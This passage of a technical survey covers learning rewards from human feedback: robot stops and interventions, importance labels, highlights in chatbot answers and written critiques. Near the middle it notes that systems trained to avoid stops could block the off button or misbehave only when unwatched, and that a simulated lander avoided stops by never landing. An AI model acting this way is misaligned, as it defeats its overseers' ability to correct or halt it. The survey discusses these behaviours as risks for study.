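If the owner stops the robot after step two, the stop-or-continue formula depends only on the total of the remaining rewards. That total is −3 whichever step was bad, so the robot learns nothing about which one it was. With the stopping-time formula, the robot can distinguish the two cases, because an owner who objected only to the table could have let it cross the carpet before stopping it.

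Neither formula has had much testing with people. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* used simulated stops, and the seven people in its user study gave only demonstrations and comparisons.

### Late, cautious and mistaken stops

The last two rows show what happens if an owner who objects to wet carpets presses the button one step late. The robot has already crossed the carpet, so under both formulas it wrongly infers that the table was the problem. With the stopping-time formula, it is over 99% sure of this after a single stop. A learner that gave even odds to a one-step delay would be much more cautious and would assign a 43% probability to the carpet being the problem.

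*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that many people intervened very late in a robot's movement, when little of the task remained and the intervention conveyed less information. A model based on several features of the robot's motion also predicted the timing better than a Boltzmann model, which suggests that people reacted to more than how far the movement fell short of the best one.

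People who stop a robot may be reacting to a lack of progress. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in the remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to take over when it stalled. The stop-or-continue formula doesn't capture this well. A stalled robot and a halted robot earn about the same reward, so the formula gives a stop a probability of about 50%. It also leaves out the option these people had, which was to take control and move the task along themselves. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the case.

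The learner makes a different error when people stop the robot out of caution. An owner might stop it beside a vase because there is a one-in-ten chance that its arm will slip. The planned trajectory contains no slip, so the learner attributes the stop to the route itself. It may then keep avoiding the vase even after the arm becomes steady enough to pass it safely.

Some stops have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour, as when the owner leans on the button by accident or wants quiet for a phone call. A learner can allow for these by assuming that a fixed share of stops is random, as some methods do for comparisons. This works only if these stops are unrelated to what the robot is doing. If the owner stops the robot for a phone call every day at six, when it cleans the kitchen, the learner will wrongly infer that the owner dislikes having the kitchen cleaned.

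### When nobody presses the button

If a stop is treated as a choice, letting the robot continue is a choice too, and the robot can learn from it. Suppose the rest of the robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 3 more or 3 less than standing still. With β = 1 and an owner who always watches, the absence of a stop raises the probability that the plan is good to 95%. If the owner watches only half the time, the probability rises to just 65%, and the robot usually can't tell which kind of owner it has.

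*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) represents this with a setting for how distracted the supervisor is. A focused supervisor reacts promptly, while a distracted one reacts only to critical errors or not at all. *MILE* (2025) gives two more reasons why people don't intervene. Intervening takes effort, so they let small mistakes pass. They also have to decide before the robot acts, based on what they predict it will do, so someone who wrongly expects the robot to steer around a jar won't stop it from hitting the jar.

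A learner can also count the absence of a stop too many times. During an hour-long run, a robot's owner has thousands of chances to stop it. If the learner treats each one as a separate decision to let the robot continue, those decisions will outweigh almost any other feedback. The stopping-time formula avoids this by treating the whole trajectory as one choice.

The owner's choice of feedback can be informative too. An owner who pressed the off button, when they could have pushed the robot's arm onto a better path or told it to avoid the carpet, presumably thought stopping was more suitable. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a "meta-choice" and model it with the same Boltzmann formula, with the types of feedback as the options.

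### Stops that make training faster

Stops can also be useful when the reward is already known. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) used them to save training time by leaving the learner fewer states to explore. Whenever the learner entered a state that a competent policy would rarely visit, a stop ended the episode with no further reward, and a new episode began.

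They prove that this does no harm if the stops exclude only states that the expert never visits. The best policy under those stops does at least as well as the expert. If the stops also exclude some states that the expert does visit, the loss is at most

H × Σ h(s)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s during an episode, and the sum covers the excluded states. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With 100 steps and excluded states whose probabilities sum to 0.02, the best policy under the stops can fall short of the expert by at most 2 points of return.

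In a small grid world, excluding half of the states made two standard algorithms learn much faster and only slightly lowered the final result. In a simulated running task, many policies trained without stops flipped the robot over and scooted along the ground. Stops based on simple limits on the robot's position and speed, taken from a good policy's behaviour, prevented this and led to better running. A program triggered all of these stops, so the experiments don't include slow or distracted supervisors.

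The method also depends on the reward being positive. If each step subtracted 1 point, a stop would end the losses, and the learner might try to cause one.

### Learning to avoid being stopped

Other methods train the robot to behave so that nobody stops it, without starting from a reward function or trying to infer one.

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) did this with a wheeled robot on pavements. A person followed with a remote control and disengaged the robot's autonomy when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. The person then put it back on the pavement and let it continue. The dataset covered 17.4 km and contained 1,926 disengagements, about one every 9 metres.

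A neural network learned to predict the probability of a disengagement at each future step from the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. The robot considered thousands of sequences, chose the one with the lowest total, carried out its first command and planned again. On 2.3 km of new pavement, it averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A policy that copied the recorded driving averaged 13.4 metres, and a reinforcement learning method that received −1 for each disengagement averaged 2.0. All three used the same recordings, so performance depends heavily on how a method uses the stops. However, the developers of the reinforcement learning method hadn't released their code, so Kahn and colleagues assembled it from existing implementations of its components and couldn't replicate it perfectly.

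A run on another 1.3 km of pavement provided more stops, and further training on the new data raised the average distance from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. However, this test used the same stretch of pavement as the additional training.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) learns from interventions, in which a person stops the robot and takes control for a few steps. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The usual approach is to train the robot to copy what the person did, but a car that copied a safety driver slamming on the brakes just before a collision would learn to brake late instead of avoiding dangerous situations. RLIF can also learn from the person's actions, but it doesn't assume they were good.

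In simulation, Luo and colleagues compared RLIF with HG-DAgger, which copies the interventions. The simulated supervisor usually stepped in when its own action was clearly better than the robot's, according to a separately trained estimate of each action's value. The scores below are averages over supervisors of three skill levels, and a score of 100 equals the performance of a reference expert.

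| Task | RLIF, supervisor reacts to poor actions | RLIF, interventions at random times | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walking | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopping | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

The advantage was larger when the supervisor was less skilled, which fits the idea that people can recognise a mistake without knowing how to correct it. But RLIF scored 90.9 on the hopping task even when interventions were timed randomly, so their timing can't explain most of its success there.

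RLIF also worked with a human operator. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance, succeeding every time after six rounds of training totaling 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. The operator could take over as well as interrupt, so these results don't show what the robot would have learned from stops alone.

### The lander that never lands

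*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested that case in simulation. In one experiment, a supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, which received only the stops here, learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided every stop but never completed the task.

Neither the stops nor anything else in the training discouraged hovering. If a supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy can avoid stops, but if the supervisor intervenes only in dangerous situations, many policies can avoid them, and most of those may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among these policies is right for every possible reward, so the choice requires information that the stops don't provide.

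Their method, RIFT, takes it from an earlier policy π₀, which can come from copying demonstrations. It maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)) ]

where φ is the probability of a stop and the KL term measures how far the new policy's choices in state sₜ have moved from those of π₀. The weight ω is small, so avoiding stops takes priority and the earlier policy decides the rest. With this addition, the lander learned to land.

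RIFT also worked better than RLIF when supervision was poor. In a version of the lander task where the supervisor reacted to any clearly inferior action, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. When stops came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded 99% of the time, while RLIF fell to 1%. Missed stops did little harm to RIFT, which succeeded 95% of the time even when the supervisor missed 99% of the mistakes. Mistaken stops did more harm, because they cut the episode short and hid what would have happened next. RIFT succeeded 91% of the time when the supervisor would have mistakenly stopped 90% of good landings, and 61% of the time when the supervisor would have stopped 99% of them.

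All the supervisors in these experiments were programs. RIFT also depends on the earlier policy containing something useful. When Pronovost and colleagues gave RIFT a policy trained only to avoid stops, which succeeded almost half the time, it barely improved on that policy.

They also found that how a program records a stop can matter as much as the penalty. If it treats the stop as the end of the task, the policy loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, so it learns to avoid stops even when the penalty is zero. In their test, this drastically lowered the lander's success rate. They therefore had the learner value the state after a stop as if the task would continue.

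Training a policy to avoid stops has a further drawback for more capable systems, which would do just as well by blocking the button or by misbehaving only when nobody was watching. A robot that instead treats stops as evidence about what its owner wants has a reason to keep the button working, as in the off-switch game.

### Interrupted answers and halted agents

Chatbot users can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. They might do so because the answer is wrong or long-winded, which counts against the model, but they might also have already found what they needed or noticed a mistake in their own question.

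The formulas for robots also fit this case poorly. They assume that the person knows what the system is about to do, but a chatbot user has to guess the quality of the rest of the answer from the part already on the screen. If an error in the second sentence makes the user give up in the fourth, the stop-or-continue formula doesn't penalize the second sentence, because everything before the stop is common to both options and cancels out. A learner would have to treat the interruption partly as a critique of what came before it.

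Language models that work as agents are closer to the robots. A user may halt a coding agent that is about to delete the wrong folder, and an agent that asks permission before running a command is choosing the "wait" option of the off-switch game. Refusing permission is easier to interpret than an ordinary stop, because the user has seen the exact command. Interpreting an ordinary stop also requires care in valuing doing nothing, since an agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

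The experiments by Kahn, Luo, Pronovost and their colleagues used physical robots or simulated control tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about interruptions as a training signal for language models. Chatbots and agents have an advantage over the robot on the pavement, because users who stop them often type what went wrong, and that message can give the reason for the stop.

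## Importance labels: marking which parts mattered

Unlike a stop or a comparison, an importance label gives part of the reason for a person's judgment. The person marks a region of an image, highlights a phrase or names a feature, and the learner assumes that it mattered to their judgment. The judgment itself has to come from other feedback. If the household robot's owner only marks the carpet, they might be pleased that it stayed dry or annoyed that it got wet.

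In the box example, choosing the large red box didn't show whether size or colour mattered. If the person had named size without choosing a clip, it would be unclear whether they wanted large boxes or small ones. The two answers together resolve the ambiguity, provided the person names the right feature.

A training program can use importance labels in three ways. It can create extra data by altering the parts that nobody marked and keeping the person's judgment the same. It can penalise the model for responding to unmarked parts. Or it can treat the label as direct evidence of how much weight a feature has in the reward.

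### Altering what nobody marked

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) developed EXPAND, a method for training game-playing systems, in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The trainers judged single actions as good or bad, although Kaufmann and colleagues describe the method in their survey as an addition to comparisons.

Every few episodes, the program replays a recent game. The trainer presses one key for a good action and another for a bad one, and draws boxes around whatever mattered. In the driving game Enduro, software outlines the cars and lanes in advance, so the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones. The program then makes five copies of the image, blurs everything outside the boxes to varying degrees, and gives each copy the original label. If braking was right because of the car ahead, it should still be right when the scenery is blurred.

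The network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action. A "good" label penalises it for ranking another action higher, and a "bad" label penalises it for ranking the judged action first. EXPAND applies these penalties to the original image and to the blurred copies. It also penalises any difference between the estimates for an image s and for its blurred copies fᵢ(s):

L = average over copies i and actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)|

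EXPAND has no reward model and also learns from the game's score, so its results are only indirect evidence about reward learning.

Guan and colleagues first tested EXPAND on five games, with programs as trainers. In Enduro, it passed a score of 60 after 80,000 steps, compared with 120,000 for an earlier method that used good/bad labels without boxes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the boxes made no difference. When the researchers instead used the boxes to penalise the network for attending to different regions from the trainer, it failed to learn a usable policy in any of the games. Blurring or cropping the whole image didn't help either, so EXPAND's advantage didn't come only from having more images.

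Three graduate students then trained the system on Enduro for up to 30 minutes at a time. They gave an average of 2,405 judgments without boxes and 2,026 with them, but the system learned much better with the boxes.

If behaviour is described as a list of features, a program can swap features instead of blurring them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to the choice, so their program swaps that feature's values between the two options and keeps the person's preference. If someone prefers a large red box to a small blue one because of its size, the program adds a preference for a large blue box over a small red one, which is the comparison the robot was missing. With five unmentioned features, one answer can produce up to 31 extra comparisons.

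In their study, 36 people chose between mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. One group of 12 made plain comparisons, another also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and the third did both and described which features mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when only one feature mattered. However, the researchers had given everyone the scoring rule, so the study shows only that people can report a rule they have just read. It did not test whether people know the reasons for their own preferences.

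### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two clips of a simulated car and asked which they preferred, then which feature was most responsible. The seven features included speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. The model of the second answer is the noisy-choice formula with features as the options:

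P(f) = exp(β |w_f| · |Φ_f(τ₁) − Φ_f(τ₂)|) / Σⱼ exp(β |wⱼ| · |Φⱼ(τ₁) − Φⱼ(τ₂)|)

Here w_f is the feature's weight in the reward, and Φ_f(τ) is its total over a trajectory. People are most likely to name a feature if it matters to them and differs a lot between the clips. (One version of the formula in the paper omits the absolute value of the weight, which would make people unlikely to name anything they dislike.)

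Suppose the robot in the box example again starts with even odds on size and colour, and whichever one the person cares about has a weight of 2. With β = 1, the person answers "size" with probability 0.88 if they care about size and 0.12 if they care about colour. The answer "size" therefore raises the robot's belief that the person cares about size to 88%, the same as when the person chose a large blue box over a small red one.

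In simulations with 20 different true rewards, the extra question led to more accurate rewards, whether the simulated users answered perfectly or made mistakes. Basu and colleagues then asked ten students 20 questions of each kind and trained a reward on each set. In ten new driving scenes, the students preferred the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. The comparison favored the new method because it matched the number of questions, not the time spent answering them. With two clips and seven features, there are 14 possible answers, so each answer can provide up to 3.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for choosing between two clips alone.

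In a pilot study, people also made more reliable comparisons when they had to name a feature (an estimated β of 5.65, compared with 1.6 when they didn't). Naming a feature may have made them think harder, but the program also chose clips with fewer differences between them for this method.

Letting people answer "I don't know" also helped. In simulations with one true reward, it raised the probability that the learner assigned to nearly correct weights from about 0.6 to 0.8. But when the learner used predictions of which questions people would skip to choose its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. Basu and colleagues suspect that their rule for choosing questions interacted badly with these predictions.

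### Making the model use the stated reason

Hwang and colleagues, whose reward models had confused the size of a cube with its colour, tried attaching the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents a clip and a reason as lists of numbers, φ and ψ, and splits the clip's list into two parts:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The first part points in the same direction as the reason, and the second is at right angles to it. Each part contributes separately to the reward. Training uses the first part to explain the person's choice, and penalises any difference between the rewards the second part gives the two clips.

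After the colours were swapped in the picking task, adding reasons raised accuracy from 16.7% to 70.7% with camera images from two tasks, and from 53.3% to 96.0% with four. A simpler method, which just had the model predict the stated feature as well, reached 29.0% with two tasks. People may not need to explain every choice. In a version without images, accuracy was 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons and 54.0% with no reasons.

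The strict penalty is less suitable when the named reason is only one of several. Hwang and colleagues tested this on two pushing tasks in which the clips differed in many relevant ways and the background colour was misleading. After the backgrounds changed, a softer version that only required the stated reason to outweigh everything else was 79.3% and 90.0% accurate on the two tasks, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version and 23.3% and 11.3% for comparisons alone. A program generated all the reasons from the true reward, so the experiments did not test what happens when people misunderstand their own choices.

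A penalty can also limit the damage from a wrong label. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model lists which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then randomly changes the irrelevant ones and penalises the reward model if its output changes. Setting those numbers to zero would be simpler, but one wrong label would then hide something the reward depends on. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh the mistake. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods, with up to 4.7 times less data.

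A person's reasons for preferring a clip can also help locate the moment that mattered. In *PREDILECT* (2024), if the person mentions the distance to people, a program finds where in that clip the distance was greatest or smallest and marks that stretch as good or bad.

### Highlights in chatbot answers

Highlights help with the credit assignment problem in long chatbot answers, which is the problem of working out which parts made an answer good or bad. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and others used this kind of fine-grained feedback to give separate rewards for different parts of an answer and for different qualities.

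In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list. The chatbot then rewrote its answer one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite and the version before it formed a training pair, with the newer version preferred. Highlights on 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs. Because the versions in each pair differed by a single edit, they had far fewer irrelevant differences to learn from than two independent answers do.

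People then judged the trained chatbots on 40 new prompts. The chatbot trained on these edits scored 1,634 on the Elo scale used in chess, and one trained on ordinary comparisons scored 1,465. That gap implies the first would win about 73% of the time, but the gap is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. A chatbot trained on just the first and last versions of each answer scored 1,612, so the intermediate steps added little. The researchers didn't test a chatbot that rewrote its answers without any highlights, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the annotators rather than the rewriting.

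Highlighting took little extra time, because annotators spent most of their time reading the two long answers. They spent 455 seconds on a pair when they highlighted, ticked reasons and chose the better answer, and 419 seconds when they only chose.

A reward model can also learn to predict the highlights, but not very precisely. The one in *Text2Grad* (2025) exactly matched 394 of 1,150 good passages and only 167 of 812 poor ones.

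### Agreement about what to mark

People who roughly agree about an answer's quality often disagree about where its problems are. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (0.47, where 0 is chance), but hardly at all on the exact passages or reasons. The highlights averaged about 79 words, often too long to isolate a specific fault.

Agreement is higher for translation, which has clearer standards, but it is still low. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared independent sets of error marks on the same translations using F1, which ranges from 0 for no matches to 1 for identical marks. The score was 0.51 when an overlap of one character counted as a match. When the marks also had to agree on the type of error, it was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.18 for grammar. Agreement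 was higher on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33). This is a problem for developers because, as systems improve, more of the remaining errors are minor. In a second dataset, agreement on missing text was only 0.20, perhaps because there is nothing on the page to highlight.

Results were similar for summaries. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the overlap between two groups of people's marks had an F1 of 0.34, or 0.20 when the error type also had to match.

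Language models can't yet dependably replace human annotators. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that they could agree with people about as well as qualified crowdworkers agreed with one another. In Almaghout and colleagues' first dataset, however, four models' annotations had an overlap of 0.39 to 0.44 with people's, compared with 0.51 between people. Those models were not the strongest available in 2026, so newer ones may do better.

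### Whether people know what moved them

Even when annotators agree, they could all be marking what is easiest to see. An owner might mark the wet patch on the carpet because it stands out, although they based their choice on how long the robot took.

Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that people readily give reasons for choices they didn't make. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. Four times, the page asking for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate". The experiment shows that a plausible reason isn't proof of what caused a choice. It doesn't show that people's ordinary reasons are false, since participants had to explain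 the text in front of them without seeing the other answer, and some of their reasons still matched the answer they had actually chosen.

There is also good evidence that people can report which attributes mattered in their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films with nine listed attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from a person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of those choices.

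In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of school choice, parents' importance ratings matched their choices less closely. The average correlation between their ratings and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.39, and following their stated weights would have changed 16% of their decisions.

All of these people had a short list of attributes to consider, like the drivers in Basu and colleagues' study. A chatbot answer comes with no such list, and an importance label concerns one choice rather than a general tendency. The evidence therefore supports feature questions more than highlights as a record of what influenced someone, though even feature questions can produce very inaccurate answers.

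### Wrong marks and missing marks

Random mistakes seem to do limited harm. When Basu and colleagues made simulated users less reliable at naming features, the results fell towards those from comparisons alone, but not below them. Consistent mistakes do more harm. If someone who wants a large box names colour because it is the most obvious difference, the probability the robot gives to size falls from 50% to 12%, and more answers of the same kind lower it further. With Peng and colleagues' swapping method, the error also creates a false comparison in which a small red box beats a large blue one, a choice the person never made and would disagree with.

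A correct label can also mislead if the learner applies it too widely. For example, a stop sign matters to an approaching car but not to one that has already passed it. Peng and colleagues therefore swap only the values that appear in the current pair, rather than assuming that an unmentioned feature is always irrelevant. They also acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into features, as when someone prefers a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce.

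The methods differ most in how they treat what people leave unmarked. EXPAND treats it as irrelevant, so if a trainer forgets to box an oncoming car, the system trains on five images in which the car is blurred and the right action is unchanged. CH-Wang and colleagues don't assume this, because their annotators didn't have to mark everything. The annotators highlighted nine disliked passages for every one they liked, so an unmarked passage could be good, unimportant or overlooked. Asking people to mark what didn't matter would reduce this ambiguity, but Peng and colleagues chose not to, partly because the list of irrelevant features could be very long.

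## Feedback in natural language

A highlight shows where something mattered, but people who want to explain what went wrong usually use words. Suppose the household robot drags its wet mop across the carpet. Its owner could respond with

- a verdict: "That was terrible."
- an instruction: "Go round the carpet."
- a description of what is good or bad: "Wet carpets are worse than dusty floors."
- a reason: "I didn't like that route because the mop was dripping."

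A verdict is an ordinary critique put into words. An instruction specifies what to do here, but not how much it matters or whether it applies in the next room. A description is about the reward function itself, so it also applies to rooms the robot hasn't seen. A reason links a judgment to a feature, so it is both a critique and an importance label. People mix these freely. For example, "No, go round, you'll soak the carpet" contains a verdict, an instruction and a reason.

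A learning algorithm needs numerical input, so each method must convert comments into numbers. The methods differ mainly in how much of a comment's information they keep. Some keep only the overall judgment, while others also try to use the reasons given for it.

### What the speaker leaves out

In the noisy-choice model of Jeon and colleagues, an instruction stands for all the trajectories that fit it, each equally likely.

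Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel through a park with a pond, and its owner says, "Do not go into the water." The robot could obey by standing still, but the owner presumably wants the parcel delivered. People fill such gaps by considering what else the speaker could have said, which linguists call pragmatic interpretation. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, her listener concludes that she didn't eat all of them, because she would have said "all" if she had.

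The Rational Speech Acts framework from cognitive science models how listeners infer what a speaker means. It starts with an imaginary literal listener who knows only the conventional meanings of words. A speaker chooses words by predicting how that listener will respond. A pragmatic listener then infers from those words what the speaker wanted. In reward learning, this calculation is the noisy-choice model with sentences as the options.

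Suppose the robot in the park assigns equal probability to the owner wanting a delivery and the owner wanting it to wait. Going round the pond returns 4 if the owner wants a delivery and 0 if not. Standing still returns 0 if the owner wants a delivery and 4 if not. Wading returns −4 in both cases.

| Sentence | Trajectories that fit | Average return if the owner wants a delivery | Average return if the owner wants it to wait |
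|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water" | Going round, standing still | 2 | 2 |
| "Stay there" | Standing still | 0 | 4 |
| "Go to the gate" | Going round, wading | 0 | −2 |

The first sentence has the same average return in both cases, so its literal meaning doesn't help the robot decide between them. But an owner who wanted the robot to wait would usually have said "Stay there". With β = 1, that owner chooses the first sentence with probability 0.12, and an owner who wants a delivery chooses it with probability 0.79. The robot's belief that it should deliver the parcel rises from 50% to 87%.

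This inference depends on which alternatives the robot lists. If the robot adds "Take the path round the pond" to the list, its belief falls back to 50%, because an owner who wanted a delivery would then also have had a better sentence available. In practice, nobody knows which sentences a person considered before speaking.

### When people instruct and when they describe

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) used a mushroom-picking game to study which kind of language a helpful speaker should use. The mushrooms come in three colours and three textures. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, solid 0 and stripes −1. A tourist visits a series of patches with three mushrooms each and picks one per patch. A guide, who can see only the first patch, sends the tourist one message, which is either an instruction, such as "pick the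 spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2".

If the tourist will make H choices, the value of a message is

U = (1/H) × (expected reward in the visible patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in an unknown patch)

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The instruction to pick the spotted red one earns 1 point there. Only a third of later patches contain that kind, and in the others the tourist has to pick at random, so the instruction earns an average of 0.25 points per later patch. The description "green is worth 2" doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms and where a random pick earns −0.67 on average, but it earns about 1.28 in each later one. The instruction is therefore better if the tourist makes only one choice (1 point against −0.67), while the description is better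 over four choices (an average of 0.79 points per patch against 0.44).

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 messages in total. The tourists would later visit zero, one or three unknown patches. People mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one choice to make and descriptions when the tourist had several, and 96 of the 99 used both.

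The researchers then gave the messages to programs that interpreted them in different ways, and calculated the average reward per mushroom in unknown patches. Perfect choices would earn 1.75.

A program that interpreted the guide's message literally earned 0.79. A pragmatic program that knew how many choices the guide was planning for earned 0.93, and one that had to infer this number from the message earned 0.94. Two programs that assumed a fixed number earned 0.83 and 0.91. The messages also helped programs that then learned by trial and error. After 25 picks, a learner with no message had fallen 12.14 points short of perfect choices, compared with 10.23 points for one that interpreted the message literally and 9.55 for one that inferred the guide's plans.

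That program can avoid a problem Milli and Dragan found, in which a learner goes wrong by assuming someone is teaching. It treats an instruction as a sign that the speaker is thinking only about the present case, so it generalises cautiously. It treats a description as a sign that the speaker is thinking further ahead.

People were also more truthful than the theory predicted. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's score should sometimes exaggerate, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2, but participants regularly chose the true message even when a false one would have earned the tourist more. A program built on the assumption that speakers are honest could therefore infer more from each description.

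The guides chose their messages from drop-down menus, and every program could interpret each message exactly. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which type of message people choose, but it doesn't address the difficulty of understanding ordinary sentences. It does illustrate one advantage of words over demonstrations, since a guide can warn someone about a poisonous mushroom without finding or picking one.

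### Keeping only the verdict

The simplest way to use free text is to estimate from it how satisfied the person was and treat the estimate as a rating. Chatbot companies already have a lot of suitable text, because users react to an answer in their next message.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on such reactions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, "positive engagement" and explicit satisfaction. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, which made up about 14% of the neutral messages the researchers inspected by hand.

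They then made two repairs. They counted a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one on a similar topic, which added about 12,310 examples. They also used gpt-oss-120b to identify 572 users who had complained about a justified refusal. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 answers with labels y from 1 to 4.

The reward model estimates the probability that the label exceeds each threshold, and its score is the expected label:

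R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The method uses the order of the labels without assuming equal steps between them.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer can be more attractive in style or length. The best of eight conventional reward models, some with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the 8-billion-parameter version did better because real users complain about long, wrong answers. On RewardBench, however, it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight conventional models. For a fixed amount of data, models did better when the data came from ten times as many users. Training a chatbot with the reward model raised the chatbot's average score on six tests from 58.1% to 62.6%, while training with a conventional reward model raised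 it to 60.4%.

The smaller model's accuracy depends heavily on the refusal check, though the 572 cases involved are only about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the check, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts that should be refused and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts that should be answered. The "positive engagement" label is also risky. Someone may ask a follow-up question because the answer interested them or because they didn't understand it, so a chatbot trained on such a reward might learn to leave things out.

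WildReward also discards most of what users wrote. "No, the French Revolution began in 1789" becomes a 2, and the date disappears.

### Revising the answer

Another approach keeps the comment's content by having a language model use it to revise the original answer. Training can then make the chatbot more likely to give the revised answer in response to the original prompt alone, so that it learns to get it right the first time. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites ILF, a method by Scheurer and others, as an example. Alternatively, the two versions can form a comparison in which the revision is preferred, as in the highlighting study by CH-Wang and colleagues.

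Peng and colleagues point out that this produces a fixed set of improved answers, not a reward model, so it can't score new answers during further training. Another problem is that a revision depends on the reviser as well as the comment. If a user complains about a date and a strong model rewrites the whole paragraph, all of its changes will be treated as the user's preferences in training. A weak model may fix the date but introduce a different error, which a program that automatically prefers the revision won't detect.

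Researchers can limit how much the reviser contributes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used revisions to test the quality of written critiques, and prohibited the editing model from answering the question itself or changing anything the critique hadn't mentioned.

### Right choices with bad critiques

That paper mainly aims to train reward models on people's written critiques. The models are *generative reward models*, language models that write out their reasons before giving a score or preference. Here, the model reads a prompt and two answers, writes a critique of both and picks the better one.

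Developers usually train such a model on ordinary comparisons. The model makes several attempts at each pair, earning 1 point if its pick matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average, including the critiques in them.

This works well for maths problems, where a wrong derivation rarely produces the right answer. But a comparison has only two possible answers, so an attempt with a worthless critique can easily be right by luck, and training then reinforces the critique too. In one example, the reward model labels two explanations of the French Revolution factually correct and selects the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors.

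Wang and colleagues measured how often models pick the correct response but give a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences, and counted a critique as flawed if it didn't sufficiently match the human one. Among correct picks by three 2025 models, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on labels.

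### Rewarding similarity to a human critique

Their method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for matching the human critique. A language model, gpt-5-mini, lists the key arguments in both critiques, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the human found a fatal error, that is the only one that counts. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer. The similarity S is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's arguments that match (precision, P) with the share of the human's arguments that the model found (recall, R):

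S = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the human made two key arguments and the model made three. If one matches, P = 1/3, R = 1/2 and S = 0.4. If two match, S = 0.8. The reward for an attempt is

- −1 if the format is invalid
- 0 if the pick is wrong
- 1 if the pick is right but S is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the pick is right and S is above 0.5

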